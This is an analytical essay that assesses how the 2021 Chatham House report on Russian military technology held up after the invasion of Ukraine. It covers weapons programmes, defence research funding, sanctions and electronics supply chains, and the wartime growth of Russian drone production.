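# The Chatham House report "Advanced Military Technology in Russia" (2021) and how its judgments held up

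## The report: its authors, sources and main argument

*Advanced military technology in Russia*, by Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021), is a study of the weapons and military technologies Russia was developing at the start of the 2020s. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published it on 23 September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The six authors tried to distinguish what Russia had from what its officials claimed it had, and to advise NATO on how to respond.

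Russia had been rebuilding its armed forces since 2008, after performing poorly in its short war with Georgia. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented five nuclear-capable weapons programmes in a speech to parliament, and they soon became known as "super weapons". Mathieu Boulègue, the report's editor, thought that such announcements had an effect of their own, whatever the state of the weapons. In many ways, he wrote, "the message itself becomes the weapon". He therefore wanted researchers to check the claims closely.

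### Authors and funding

Boulègue, then a research fellow at Chatham House, wrote the introduction. Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, wrote the chapter on research and innovation. It discusses the Advanced Research Foundation (ARF) and Era, the defence ministry's research campus on the Black Sea. The state founded the ARF in 2012 to fund risky military and dual-use projects, and observers often compare it with the US agency DARPA. Richard Connolly, a specialist on the Russian economy, wrote about the super weapons. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst in Geneva who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, covered space. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, wrote about military robotics, and Margarita Konaev of Georgetown University wrote about artificial intelligence.

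The chapters by Bendett and Konaev use several technical terms. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft flown by a remote operator or by its own software. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until a target appears, then destroys itself in striking it. A ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle. Under remote control, a person steers the machine and chooses its targets. Autonomy means that software does some or all of this, often using machine vision, which is software that recognises objects or terrain in camera images. Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio, radar and satellite signals. Command and control covers the people, procedures and software through which commanders receive information and give orders.

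Each of the six authors is responsible for their own chapter, but all of them agreed on the summary and the policy recommendations. The Russia Strategic Initiative of US European Command, the American military headquarters in Stuttgart, paid for the work. Neither the command nor the US government endorses the authors' views. Three anonymous reviewers commented on the whole paper.

The report shows little sign of overstating the Russian threat, although a headquarters that plans against Russia has an obvious interest in seeing that threat taken seriously. Podvig judged Russia's anti-satellite work too small to seriously endanger other countries' space systems, and Connolly advised Western planners against building their own equivalents of the super weapons.

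### "Good enough"

Boulègue's argument starts from the view that Russia's leaders see their country as a great power in conflict with stronger rivals, chiefly the United States and NATO and increasingly China, and believe that its conventional (non-nuclear) forces are weaker than theirs. They look for "force multipliers", technologies that make an existing force more effective, and for "asymmetric" technologies, which exploit an opponent's dependencies, instead of trying to match its strengths everywhere. Electronic warfare is the standard example. An army that cannot match NATO's aircraft and sensors may still be able to cut the radio links between them.

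Boulègue wrote that Russian technology "only needs to be good enough to contest and deny" the advantage of better-equipped competitors. For example, a missile does not have to be better than its American counterpart if the threat of it keeps American ships at a distance.

The low standard also suits Russia's defence industry, the largely state-owned arms makers and design bureaus known by the Russian abbreviation OPK. The industry has only a limited ability to produce genuinely new systems, so it repairs, upgrades and adapts existing ones. Boulègue traced many "new" systems back to Soviet designs, and warned that what Russia calls modernisation includes both new equipment and refurbished old equipment.

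Connolly's chapter has the clearest cases. The Kinzhal, which Putin presented as a hypersonic missile, is a modified version of the army's Iskander, a ground-launched ballistic missile. Russian designers mounted it under a modified MiG-31 interceptor, so that the aircraft's speed and height add to the missile's own, and its reported range is about 2,000 kilometres. The Avangard puts a manoeuvring glide vehicle on top of a Soviet-era intercontinental missile. The glider comes from a Soviet research project that Russia revived after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It flies more slowly than an ordinary ballistic warhead, but its advantage is that it can change course to evade missile defences. Connolly praised such combinations as shortcuts to innovation that were cheaper and less risky than starting from nothing.

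Connolly also saw limits to these shortcuts. To hit a moving ship, a force needs sensors that find it, track it and pass its position to the launcher in time, and he judged this chain "underdeveloped" in Russia. A faster missile might therefore have little more chance of sinking an aircraft carrier than an older, slower one. He added that this limit did not apply to fixed targets. Whether the whole system works is a better test of "good enough" than a missile's speed or range.

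Zysk concluded that military change had so far been slow, as one would expect if most new systems are adaptations. She described a "gradual evolution rather than a revolutionary change" in the character of Russian warfare, with new technologies added piece by piece to existing weapons. She listed corruption, the emigration of skilled people and Western sanctions among the factors slowing change. Konaev noted that despite import substitution, the replacement of foreign components with domestic ones, the civilian technology sector still relied on foreign chip-making equipment. Zysk did not rule out a sudden advance, because research into untried technologies can produce one and she thought Russia unusually willing to take risks and experiment.

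Boulègue and Podvig differ on who drives weapons development. Boulègue held that the defence industry can deliver what the armed forces say they need, and pointed to the drone and electronic warfare industries that Russia built up after the war with Georgia. Podvig, writing about space, found that design bureaus pursue what they already know how to make and that the military mostly chooses from what they offer. In his view, several of the anti-satellite projects served their developers' interests more than any particular military mission. Both can be right, since a country may respond quickly to a painful lesson in one field and let developers set the direction in another. If Podvig is right, the existence of a project is poor evidence that the general staff wants the weapon or knows what to do with it.

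### Two ways of getting Russia wrong

Connolly complained that Western reactions to new Russian weapons swing between "over-reaction and contempt". The joint recommendations warn that governments will make bad policy and buy the wrong equipment if they exaggerate the danger. The recommendations also warn against dismissing it because Russian industry is troubled and less advanced than its rivals, since governments will then fail to imagine how Russia might use modest technology in disruptive ways.

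The report advises NATO not to copy each Russian system, and says it would be cheaper to attack what the new weapons depend on, such as sensors and command and control. It also advises politicians to avoid talk of a "capabilities gap", which it says would only embolden Moscow, and calls for more sanctions on precision engineering and electronic components.

The report's warning against both overrating and underrating Russian forces is nearly impossible to refute as a prediction, because somebody would have done one or the other whatever those forces went on to do. The report has to be judged on its more specific claims. For instance, the authors wrote that progress on some hypersonic systems was "probably overstated both by Russia and by Western analysts", and that anti-satellite weapons still lacked a clear mission.

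### The evidence

*Advanced Military Technology in Russia* is based on open sources and has more than 280 footnotes. A large share of these cite the Russian state or media close to it: defence ministry web pages, Putin's speeches, the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* and the general staff's journal *Military Thought*. Many of the others cite Western research institutes and independent specialists.

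Articles in which Russian officers argue about future war are a fair guide to what those officers think. A ministry's account of its own progress is weaker evidence, and the report does not always distinguish planned equipment from equipment Russia already had. For example, Bendett's table of the main drones "deployed by the Russian armed forces" includes two concepts whose range was still "to be determined".

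Bendett treats one prominent claim more carefully. On 21 May 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Russia had begun mass-producing robots with artificial intelligence that could fight autonomously. Bendett reported the statement but added that Shoigu had not specified which machines he meant and that military experts were debating which ones might fit. Earlier in the same chapter he had written that human operators remotely controlled practically all of Russia's uncrewed systems. He does not call the minister's claim false, but a reader who puts the two passages together will not conclude that Russia had large numbers of autonomous combat robots in 2021.

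The other main evidence came from combat. Russia intervened in Syria in 2015, and defence industry engineers went along to watch their equipment in use. Konaev cited a press report that Russia had tested more than 600 new weapons and other items there, about 200 of them "next-generation". That figure does not measure how well they worked, but Bendett reported some failures, including faults in a combat ground robot's communications and gun. He also pointed out that Russia, like the United States and NATO, had used its uncrewed systems mostly against poorly equipped opponents, who could do little to jam or shoot down a drone.

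The fighting in eastern Ukraine, where Russia had been involved since 2014, was closer to a war between modern armies, but Moscow officially denied taking part, so the evidence came largely from outsiders, such as the investigative group Bellingcat, which documented Russian jamming equipment there in 2018. Some of this evidence was unreliable. Konaev wrote that in July 2014 Russian forces used drones to direct artillery fire and destroyed four Ukrainian brigades, a claim she took from an American military journal. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, give much smaller losses for what seems to be the same strike, near the village of Zelenopillya. They report that it killed over 30 soldiers, wounded another 100, and destroyed two battalions' worth of vehicles and equipment. A brigade normally has thousands of soldiers, so Konaev's account appears to greatly exaggerate the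 damage, though the method of attack it describes was real and important.

### The quarrel over pre-war estimates

Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien wrote their study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, to find out why so many experts had expected Russia to defeat Ukraine within days or weeks. They collected 181 pieces of research and commentary, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media, and sorted them by their claims about the Russian military, the Ukrainian military and the likely course of a war. They also held three workshops with intelligence analysts, historians and former officials.

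Cohen and O'Brien found a consensus dominated by 10 to 20 analysts. These experts described a Russian force that reform had transformed, with new aircraft, precise missiles, formidable electronic warfare and recent experience from Syria. They hardly mentioned corruption in the Russian military, largely assumed that its supply system worked, and did little study of Ukraine's army in its own right. Their certainty struck Cohen and O'Brien most. In November 2021, CSIS itself had published a forecast that Russian forces could overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours". Cohen and O'Brien argue that such pessimism gave Western governments a reason to withhold weapons that they assumed would arrive too late or go to waste.

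Cohen and O'Brien name neither the Chatham House report nor any of its six authors in their review of these assessments, so it would be wrong to treat their study as a verdict on the report. But two of the report's authors had ties to institutions where Cohen and O'Brien say the expert community was based. Bendett worked at CNA, and Connolly was an associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute.

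Cohen and O'Brien's criticisms fit some parts of the report better than others. The summary and recommendations, addressed to NATO, do not forecast a quick victory over Ukraine. Zysk named corruption as an obstacle to innovation, but not as a reason to expect an army to break down in the field. Konaev, however, opened her chapter by writing that Shoigu had "successfully shepherded the Russian military modernization effort", which expresses the confidence that Cohen and O'Brien attack.

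Cohen and O'Brien were already calling for "analytical accountability" in the spring of 2022, so specialists had begun to respond well before the CSIS study appeared. In War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022), an analyst of the Russian military admitted that many in the field were shocked by what they saw. The analyst also warned against drawing simple conclusions about Russian military power as a whole from a bungled invasion.

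A month later, *What the Experts Got Wrong (and Right) About Russian Military Power* (Dougherty, Gentile and colleagues, 2022) brought together two specialists on the Russian military, Michael Kofman and Dara Massicot, and two generalists. Dougherty's follow-up article, *Strange Debacle* (War on the Rocks, 2022), drew out the main themes. Performance in combat is hard to predict, and the Russian plan ignored Russia's own doctrine and exercises, even the basic rule of having a single commander. Analysts who had studied how Russia intended to fight had therefore studied an approach its leaders then abandoned. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later offered a more structural explanation, that choices and trade-offs in the design of the force had left Russia badly placed for this type of war.

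The point about the plan is strong for the first weeks of the invasion. The point about unpredictability, which The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) also made against the CSIS study, supports both sides. If nobody can reliably foresee how an army will fight, nobody had grounds for a timetable in hours or days, so the complaint about false certainty still holds.

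Dougherty's article also covers corruption and the falsification of reports within the Russian forces. This matters for work like the Chatham House report because outside researchers who use defence ministry figures depend on what lower-ranking officers chose to report.

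## Research funding, defence industry and sanctions

Katarzyna Zysk's chapter in the Chatham House report describes how the Russian state organised military research, relying largely on the defence ministry's own figures. She is more cautious about what the research had produced.

### A research system run from the top

Zysk called Russia an outlier among the major powers. Commercial firms now drive most of the technical progress that armed forces want to use, but in Russia the state still set the priorities and assigned the work. From about 2012 the government modified this model by creating bodies to bring together officers, arms makers, universities and private companies.

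The Advanced Research Foundation (ARF) began with projects that other organisations had started in Soviet times. It later moved into artificial intelligence, uncrewed vehicles, superconductors and the 3D printing of metals. According to the defence ministry, the ARF was running 40 projects in 2020, 15 of which had begun in 2019. In May 2020 the Vityaz, an uncrewed submersible that the ARF helped to develop, reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench.

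Era, the research campus at Anapa, works mainly for the armed forces. Its 14 research fields include robotics, small spacecraft, pattern recognition, weather support and "weapons based on new physical principles", the Russian term for directed-energy and similar weapons. A deputy prime minister chairs its council, and the president of the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre, oversees the research. By March 2021 Era had eight "scientific companies", military units whose soldiers do research. The ministry hoped many of these soldiers would stay on as defence scientists.

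The defence ministry's innovation directorate coordinates Era and, by its own count, works with more than 1,200 other organisations. Its former head, Colonel Vyacheslav Presnukhin, admitted in 2014 that industry had built many robots without considering what the armed services needed, and most were useless to them. The directorate then began sending staff to exercises and trials to collect requirements. A separate ministry commission manages the projects that go forward. It assessed 120 projects in 2019 and approved 42.

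These numbers show that the system was busy, but not whether it was productive. Zysk did not say how many of the 42 projects reached the troops, and the 35 per cent approval rate could reflect strict standards or a shortage of good ideas. She left open whether such a centralised network would produce much innovation and whether the ministry could keep track of everyone in it. One precedent was the Skolkovo innovation centre, which the government created outside Moscow in 2009 and promoted as a Russian Silicon Valley. Zysk called its results "less than impressive".

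### Money badly used

Zysk thought that military research suffered from a wider stagnation. The Global Innovation Index ranked Russia 62nd in 2013 and 43rd in 2016, then 45th in 2017, 46th in 2018 and 2019, and 47th in 2020. The four-place drop after 2016 is small, and the index covers the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about missile designers. It is better evidence about the civilian firms whose ideas Era and the ARF hoped to use.

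Leonid Gokhberg, who directs a statistics institute at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow and sits on the index's advisory board, thought that Russia used its existing resources inefficiently and that a bad business climate and poor regulation gave companies little reason to innovate. He did not think a lack of money was the main problem. Zysk added other problems that a bigger research budget would not remove: low labour productivity, corruption, weak courts, poor protection of intellectual property and a state sector that had kept growing since 2000.

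The defence industry was also short of specialists. In a 2019 poll by the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, 53 per cent of Russians aged 18 to 24 said they would like to move abroad permanently. Far fewer people emigrate than say they would like to, and Zysk wrote only that a brain drain might become a growing problem. The problem did grow, and *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (Boulègue, 2025) cites an estimate that 70,000 IT specialists left the country after the invasion of Ukraine.

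### Could Russia afford its new weapons?

Richard Connolly was more optimistic about the defence industry than Zysk was about the wider economy. He argued that arms makers innovated at an appreciably higher rate than civilian firms because Russia directs most of its support for innovation to military science. He cited the steady flow of new designs, including the "super weapons", as evidence. But new designs are an imperfect measure of useful innovation, given Podvig's doubts about what drives the design bureaus.

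Connolly also saw no reason to think the effort was financially unsustainable, but his evidence was thin. Remarks in February 2021 by Sergei Ivanov, defence minister from 2001 to 2007, suggested that in his time the super weapons took about a fifth of the research money in the state defence order, the government's annual programme of arms purchases and military research. That research budget grew significantly after Ivanov left. Connolly inferred that spending on the new weapons was unlikely to have prevented the development of others.

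The inference holds only if the cost of the weapons did not grow much faster than the budget. If the budget had doubled while their cost tripled, their share would have risen from 20 to 30 per cent. This kind of increase is quite possible, because flight tests and production usually cost far more than early design work, and most of the testing and production came after 2007. Connolly dates the development of the Sarmat, a very large intercontinental missile, from 2009, so Ivanov's fifth can hardly include it. The Avangard glider failed several tests in the 2010s before it succeeded. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, needed special submarines to carry it. A fifth of the research budget was also already a lot to spend on a handful of weapons.

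The report gives no total for Russian spending on military research or on artificial intelligence. Margarita Konaev wrote that Russia spent much less on research than the United States or China, in absolute terms and as a share of GDP, but did not give the amounts.

Connolly's claim that Russia does well by adapting old designs is easier to check. In March 2022 Russia announced that it had fired a Kinzhal at an underground arms depot in western Ukraine. Connolly had taken the new missiles more seriously as a threat to fixed targets like this one. In May 2023 Ukraine reported shooting down a Kinzhal near Kyiv with a Patriot, an American air-defence system, and the Pentagon confirmed it. Adaptation had therefore given Russia a usable weapon quickly, though not the unstoppable one that Putin had advertised. The Sarmat has a worse record. The commander of Russia's missile forces had expected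 it to enter service in 2022, but it missed that date despite a successful test flight in April. In September 2024 satellite images showed a large crater at its test silo in northern Russia, which analysts including Podvig took as a sign of a failed test. This does not count heavily against Connolly's claim, because the Sarmat is a new missile that takes over the job of a Soviet one rather than an adaptation of the kind he praised.

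### Sanctions before the invasion

Bendett and colleagues wanted more sanctions but said little about what the existing ones had achieved. Zysk gave the subject one sentence, writing that the Western sanctions imposed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 had limited modernisation projects and slowed progress "in selected areas".

The clearest example of the effect of sanctions, in Podvig's chapter on space, is GLONASS, Russia's counterpart to the American GPS, which needs 24 satellites for full coverage. The newer GLONASS-K satellites contain imported electronics made for use in space, which Russia had trouble obtaining after 2014. Podvig did not expect the system to fail, because Russia could go on launching satellites of the previous generation, although it might have to launch more of them. Sanctions delayed the new satellites and made it more expensive to rely on the old ones, but Russia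 kept its navigation system.

The end of cooperation with Ukrainian companies did similar damage. It contributed to setbacks in the Pion-NKS programme, a series of satellites meant to help the Russian navy find targets at sea. The first flew only in June 2021. Connolly had named weak target-finding as the main limit on Russia's hypersonic missiles, so the delay mattered for those missiles too. Samuel Bendett added that Russian industry was struggling with microelectronics and engines for its uncrewed vehicles.

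None of the six authors estimated how much the sanctions had delayed Russia or how much money they had cost it. They also did not discuss how Russian buyers might get the same parts through other countries, which became the central problem after 2022. They based their recommendation on a plausible mechanism and a few cases.

### More money, fewer new designs

The report's joint conclusions in 2021 called the defence industry "a formidable machine", despite its obstacles to innovation. In July 2025 Boulègue, the report's editor, described the industry's condition as "one of regression".

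The government had certainly not starved it of money. Defence and security took almost a third of federal spending by 2023, and Boulègue gives a projection of 6.3 per cent of GDP for defence in 2025, the highest level since the end of the Cold War. (He also writes that more than a third of Russia's GDP now comes from the defence industry. That is hard to believe if the state spends 6.3 per cent of GDP on defence.)

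Boulègue found the bottlenecks in the industry's finances, workforce, machinery and structure. The state does not pay for weapons in advance, so manufacturers borrow to build them and complain that the eventual payments do not cover production costs and interest. Estimates of the worker shortage range from 140,000 to 400,000, and the higher figure is about a fifth of the industry's workforce. Factories trying to raise output are wearing out their machinery faster than they can modernise it. Rostec, a state conglomerate, controls about 75 per cent of the companies in the industry, and Boulègue argues that its dominance has weakened competition and research.

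A pre-war plan to make the defence industry less dependent on military orders has also failed. In 2016 the government wanted civilian and dual-use goods to make up 30 per cent of the industry's output by 2025 and half by 2030. Manufacturers lacked suitable production lines and the money to build them, and once the war began, military production took up their capacity.

Connolly was therefore right that Russia could find the money for weapons, but money was only part of the problem. Gokhberg's complaint about how resources were used is closer to what Boulègue describes, although it concerned the whole economy in peacetime.

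Boulègue expects "innovation stagnation" under the state armament programme for 2025–34, meaning that Russia will probably simplify and slow its production, accept lower quality, and concentrate on systems already proven in battle. In his account, import substitution has fallen short. Domestic producers cannot meet all of Russia's needs, and its remaining foreign partners cannot fully replace high-quality Western parts. He still thinks the industry can make weapons "good enough" to threaten Ukraine and NATO, and he notes that makers of drones and armoured vehicles have coped better than others. Much of this is a forecast about a ten-year programme, so it is too early to say whether it is correct.

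Outsiders still know little about the research budget. In a May 2024 decree, Putin set goals of raising total Russian research spending, civilian and military, to at least 2 per cent of GDP by 2030 and of doubling private investment in innovation. Because the armament programme is classified, these targets do not show how much of the money would go to weapons.

CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* draws on the decree, many other policy documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. The route to new weapons it describes hardly resembles the one in Zysk's chapter. Civilian engineers and volunteers built early versions of some of the most successful drones, often in garages. The state later paid to standardise and mass-produce the models that worked at the front. CSIS also found that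 companies with both civilian and military customers made better use of artificial intelligence than purely military firms.

Developers on Telegram have reasons to advertise their successes, although the interviews provided some check on their claims. If CSIS is right, Connolly's view that the defence industry is the faster innovator does not hold for small drones and their software. Zysk's doubts about central direction look well founded, but the state was more adaptable than a purely top-down model would imply, because it recognised and paid for some good ideas from outside. None of this contradicts Boulègue, who is mainly concerned with established manufacturers' difficulty in building genuinely new advanced systems.

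### Where the electronics came from

The small drones depend on foreign parts, and CSIS tried to find out which countries' companies make them. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign components recovered from Russian weapons, which had more than 5,350 entries by January 2026. From the components found in drones, CSIS selected those that a drone would need to run artificial intelligence on board. This left 705 components: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. CSIS sorted them by the country where the manufacturer has its headquarters.

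American companies accounted for about 69 per cent of the memory units, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors, and for more than half of the total. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of the total, and their share was highest among the sensors, at about 16 per cent. Swiss companies supplied over a fifth of the processors.

The count is good evidence that Western electronics kept reaching Russian drone makers, but it covers only components that Ukraine has recovered and identified, which are not a random sample of what Russia builds. CSIS included every processor that could in theory support artificial intelligence, so some of the 705 components may not have been used for that purpose. Where a chip was made, who sold it to Russia and when cannot be inferred from the location of the manufacturer's headquarters. CSIS does not accuse the American manufacturers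 of supplying Russia deliberately.

The low Chinese share is an especially poor measure of China's importance. After 2022, direct exports of restricted electronics to Russia from Western countries and their allies fell sharply, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. CSIS calls China the main channel through which such parts reach Russia. Many of the goods Chinese traders ship carry an American brand. One drone model that Ukraine has examined has a computing module from the American company Nvidia mounted on a Chinese circuit board.

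India became the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, according to 2024 reporting cited by CSIS. The shipments included advanced servers with Nvidia chips and other computing hardware worth $300 million, and drug companies were among the exporters. India has not joined the Western sanctions, so these sales were legal under Indian law. The United States has sanctioned some Indian firms in response, which raises the risk for exporters, but it is still pursuing intermediaries one at a time.

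Sanctions therefore failed to keep ordinary electronics out of Russian weapons, though they may still have had some effect. Boulègue believes they have weakened the industry's ability to produce and innovate, and that tighter sanctions would widen the technological gap with the West until Russia could no longer close it. His evidence does not separate the effect of sanctions from that of the war, which has strained the same factories, and many of the weaknesses he lists predate both. The Russian government's draft strategy for uncrewed aviation partly supports him, since it still lists engines, flight controllers, electronics and navigation modules among the things Russia needs to learn to make at home.

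The difference between the GLONASS satellites and the drones is probably due to the parts they use. The drones mostly use commercial chips, which manufacturers sell in huge numbers for civilian products and traders can easily resell. Electronics made for space have few manufacturers and few customers, so a government has a better chance of noticing where they go. The same should be true of advanced machine tools. The 2021 recommendation listed both precision engineering and electronic components as targets for sanctions, but precision engineering is likely to be much easier to control. Boulègue's account of worn-out machinery suggests that Russian industry is also vulnerable in this area.

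## Drones and ground robots

In 2021 Russia's drones could scout at long range but had very little ability to strike targets. Bendett and colleagues cite Shoigu as saying in August 2020 that Russia had about 2,000 drones. It relied mainly on small reconnaissance aircraft such as the Orlan-10, which has a range of 120 kilometres. According to Bendett's chapter, tank and motorised rifle brigades had their own drone companies, and even the engineer and railway brigades had drone units. Operators on the ground flew nearly all of these aircraft by remote control.

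The drones' most important use was finding targets for artillery. An operator spots a target through the drone's camera, passes its position to the gunners, and watches where the shells land so that the gunners can correct their aim. Russian officers call this a reconnaissance-fire contour. Bendett thought such contours posed "the greatest challenge to adversary forces".

Two wars had shown that Russia lacked armed drones. In Syria, it flew drones around the clock from 2015 but had to send pilots to strike distant targets. In the 2020 war over Nagorny Karabakh, Azerbaijan used armed drones and loitering munitions to destroy much of the Armenian side's armour and artillery. Russia had almost none of either in service. After that war, the defence ministry asked industry to speed up its work on both, and much of Bendett's chapter is about the machines that industry was promising.

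### Orlan-10, Lancet and Orion

Bendett's judgment about artillery held up well. Russia has used the Orlan-10 to direct artillery fire since the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, despite heavy losses of the drone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) lists it among the reconnaissance drones of Rubicon, the defence ministry's elite drone centre.

The Lancet, a loitering munition, was little more than an announcement in 2021. Rostec had said that February that Russia had tested it in Syria. It could fly for 40 minutes at 100 kilometres an hour, a range of roughly 65 kilometres. Its developers also wanted to fly groups of Lancets as an aerial "minefield" against aircraft, but there has been little sign of this in the war. The Lancet was successful against ground targets, however. Russia used it in growing numbers from the second half of 2022, and by 2023 it was one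 of the main threats to Ukrainian howitzers and air-defence vehicles behind the front. Russia has since used cheaper drones for some of these attacks.

The Orion, a larger, reusable drone that Russia acquired in late 2020 as its first official combat drone, did much less. It carried out some strikes early in the invasion, but Ukraine shot several down and it never became a major weapon. Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar drones, the type that had done so well for Azerbaijan, also became less common at the front after the first months. Russia's planners probably took too general a lesson from the war in Karabakh, where large, slow drones had succeeded against weak air defences.

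### The Okhotnik

The S-70 Okhotnik is a heavy, stealthy jet drone that first flew in 2019. The defence ministry wanted the pilot of an Su-57 fighter to direct several of them at once. In her chapter, Margarita Konaev wrote that deliveries might begin in 2024, but noted that some Russian and Western analysts doubted that Russia could deliver large combat drones at all.

On 5 October 2024 a Russian Okhotnik drone came down near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* carried the initial account that Ukrainian forces had shot down a Russian bomber. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, a news report for the defence publisher Janes, described footage that appears to show a crewed Russian aircraft shooting the drone down at high altitude. Other reports identified the attacker as an Su-57, but Jennings could not confirm this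 from the video. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) concluded that Russia had destroyed its own drone after losing control of it.

The loss is therefore well established, but its cause is uncertain. The Independent reported that Ukrainian jamming might have caused the malfunction, and that Russia later fired an Iskander missile at the crash site to destroy what was left.

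Accounts of the mission differ slightly. EurAsian Times' *Russia's 1st "Stealth" Aircraft Shot Down* reported that the wreckage included the remains of a satellite-guided glide bomb, which suggests a strike mission. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* described a trial flight alongside an Su-57 from the Akhtubinsk air base, about 600 kilometres from the front. Both accounts can be true if Russia was testing an armed prototype in combat. Euromaidan Press added that Russia had reportedly built only two prototypes, though other press reports put the number at four. Either way, the Okhotnik was still experimental in the autumn of the year deliveries were supposed to begin, so the sceptics Konaev cited were right about the timetable.

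### Ground robots

Russian companies built some of their ground robots from scratch and converted others from tanks and armoured vehicles. The best known was the Uran-9, an armed robot the size of a small tank, controlled from up to four kilometres away. In a 2018 trial in Syria, it repeatedly lost contact with its operators, who also struggled to see what was around it. It also could not fire effectively on the move. The defence ministry still planned a unit of 20 Uran-9s to work out how to use them, and sent some to the Zapad exercise in September 2021.

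Bendett expected trials like these to help define how Russian ground forces would fight. He also cited Russian critics who thought that heavy artillery would "annihilate" such vehicles in a battle between two well-armed forces. The war in Ukraine has been fought between two such forces, and no well-documented case of an Uran-9 fighting there has emerged. The likeliest explanation is that commanders agreed with the critics.

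The Marker, built for the ARF, was a test vehicle for machine vision, autonomous driving and the control of groups of robots. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, announced that four Markers were going to the Donbas and boasted that they would be able to destroy Western tanks. No evidence emerged that they did. Bendett had called the Marker only a test vehicle, and the lack of such evidence does not show that it failed as one.

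The ground robots that did become common are much simpler. They are small tracked or wheeled carriers that take ammunition, food and water to forward positions and sometimes bring back the wounded. Both armies use them because drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for trucks. *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes Ukrainian supply robots as so important to isolated troops that Rubicon's crews hunt them. Russian soldiers have also put weapons on such carriers. In March 2024 they sent tracked robots with grenade launchers into an attack near Berdychi, where Ukrainian drones destroyed them. Bendett had mentioned supply robots only in passing, as one of several kinds of small vehicle under development.

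### Underwater vehicles

The 2021 summary calls Russia's deep-diving underwater vehicles "one of the greatest challenges" to Western forces. In his own chapter, Bendett more mildly calls them "one of the growing challenges". He adds that the navy was far from using such vehicles in large numbers, and that only one, the Galtel, had worked in a combat zone, where it mapped the waters around the Syrian port of Tartus.

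Nothing made public since then justifies the higher ranking. The uncrewed craft that changed the naval war were Ukrainian boats carrying explosives, which sank or damaged Russian warships and helped push the Black Sea Fleet away from Ukraine's coast. In the Baltic, investigators looking into damaged seabed cables have mostly examined merchant ships that dragged their anchors. Putin did announce a successful test of the Poseidon torpedo in October 2025, but a test of a nuclear weapon is weak evidence about the reconnaissance vehicles that make up most of Bendett's list. Russia may have done more on the seabed than outsiders know, because such work is secret, but the ranking looks wrong as a forecast of what would trouble NATO most.

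### Cheap drones in very large numbers

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, often a quadcopter with an explosive charge, that an operator steers into a target using live video from its camera. Many cost a few hundred dollars. Bendett does not discuss them in his chapter, but they became the most common Russian strike drones of the war.

Putin said in September 2024 that the armed forces had received about 140,000 drones of all types in 2023. In April 2025 he said they had received more than 1.5 million in 2024, and that about 4,000 FPV drones were reaching the front every day. He has an obvious interest in reporting large numbers, and nobody outside the Russian government can audit them. Even if he exaggerated several times over, the increase from Shoigu's 2,000 is enormous. The totals are not directly comparable, however, because Shoigu was counting a fleet of reusable aircraft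 and most FPV drones make a single flight.

Molniya ("lightning") is the name of two unrelated Russian drones. The one in the 2021 report is a planned stealthy jet drone from Kronstadt, which would fly in swarms launched from other aircraft. The other is a cheap wartime drone, which ISW describes as mass-produced and made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of 30 kilometres. Different versions strike targets, carry out reconnaissance, lay mines or carry smaller drones towards the enemy.

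Cheap remote-controlled drones are most vulnerable to jamming, which breaks the radio link to the operator. Russia's most successful answer was to send the signals through a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid*, a mid-2026 study of how well Russia uses foreign help, credits fibre-optic drones with much of Rubicon's success in driving Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Crews used them to attack the few narrow roads that supplied the Ukrainians. Russia founded Rubicon in August 2024, eight months before Ukrainian strikes disabled its only fibre-optic plant, so the loss of the plant does not support CSIS's claim that Rubicon could not have existed without Chinese cable. Chinese cable has certainly mattered since the strikes, at a price that CSIS puts 150 per cent higher.

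In 2022 Russia began buying drones from Iran for long-range attacks, although Bendett had expected Russian companies to win new export markets for their own combat drones. According to CSIS, Russian officials inspected drones at an Iranian airfield in June, and the first transfer began on 5 August. The most important model was the Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies to programmed coordinates and explodes there. It works more like a slow, cheap cruise missile than the armed drones Russia had admired in Karabakh.

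Moscow and Tehran began planning a drone factory in Russia in February 2023. CSIS reports that Russia eventually localised nearly 90 per cent of the production of the Geran, its version of the Iranian drone, and completed a contract for 6,000 of them ahead of schedule. In September 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 2,700 a month. On the night of 6–7 September, the Ukrainian air force counted 810 attacking drones, including decoys.

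ISW believes that in about June 2025 Russia began fitting some Geran drones with cameras and radio modems so that operators could steer them at moving targets such as trains. Groups of drones can also relay signals to one another, which keeps a distant drone in contact with its operator and makes jamming harder. These changes extend remote control rather than replace it, although some Russian drones now use software to find targets.

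RAND wrote in October 2024 that Russia's ambitions for home-grown drones had been "slow to take flight". That was a fair description of the Okhotnik, but much less so of Russian drone production as a whole, which by then was growing very fast.

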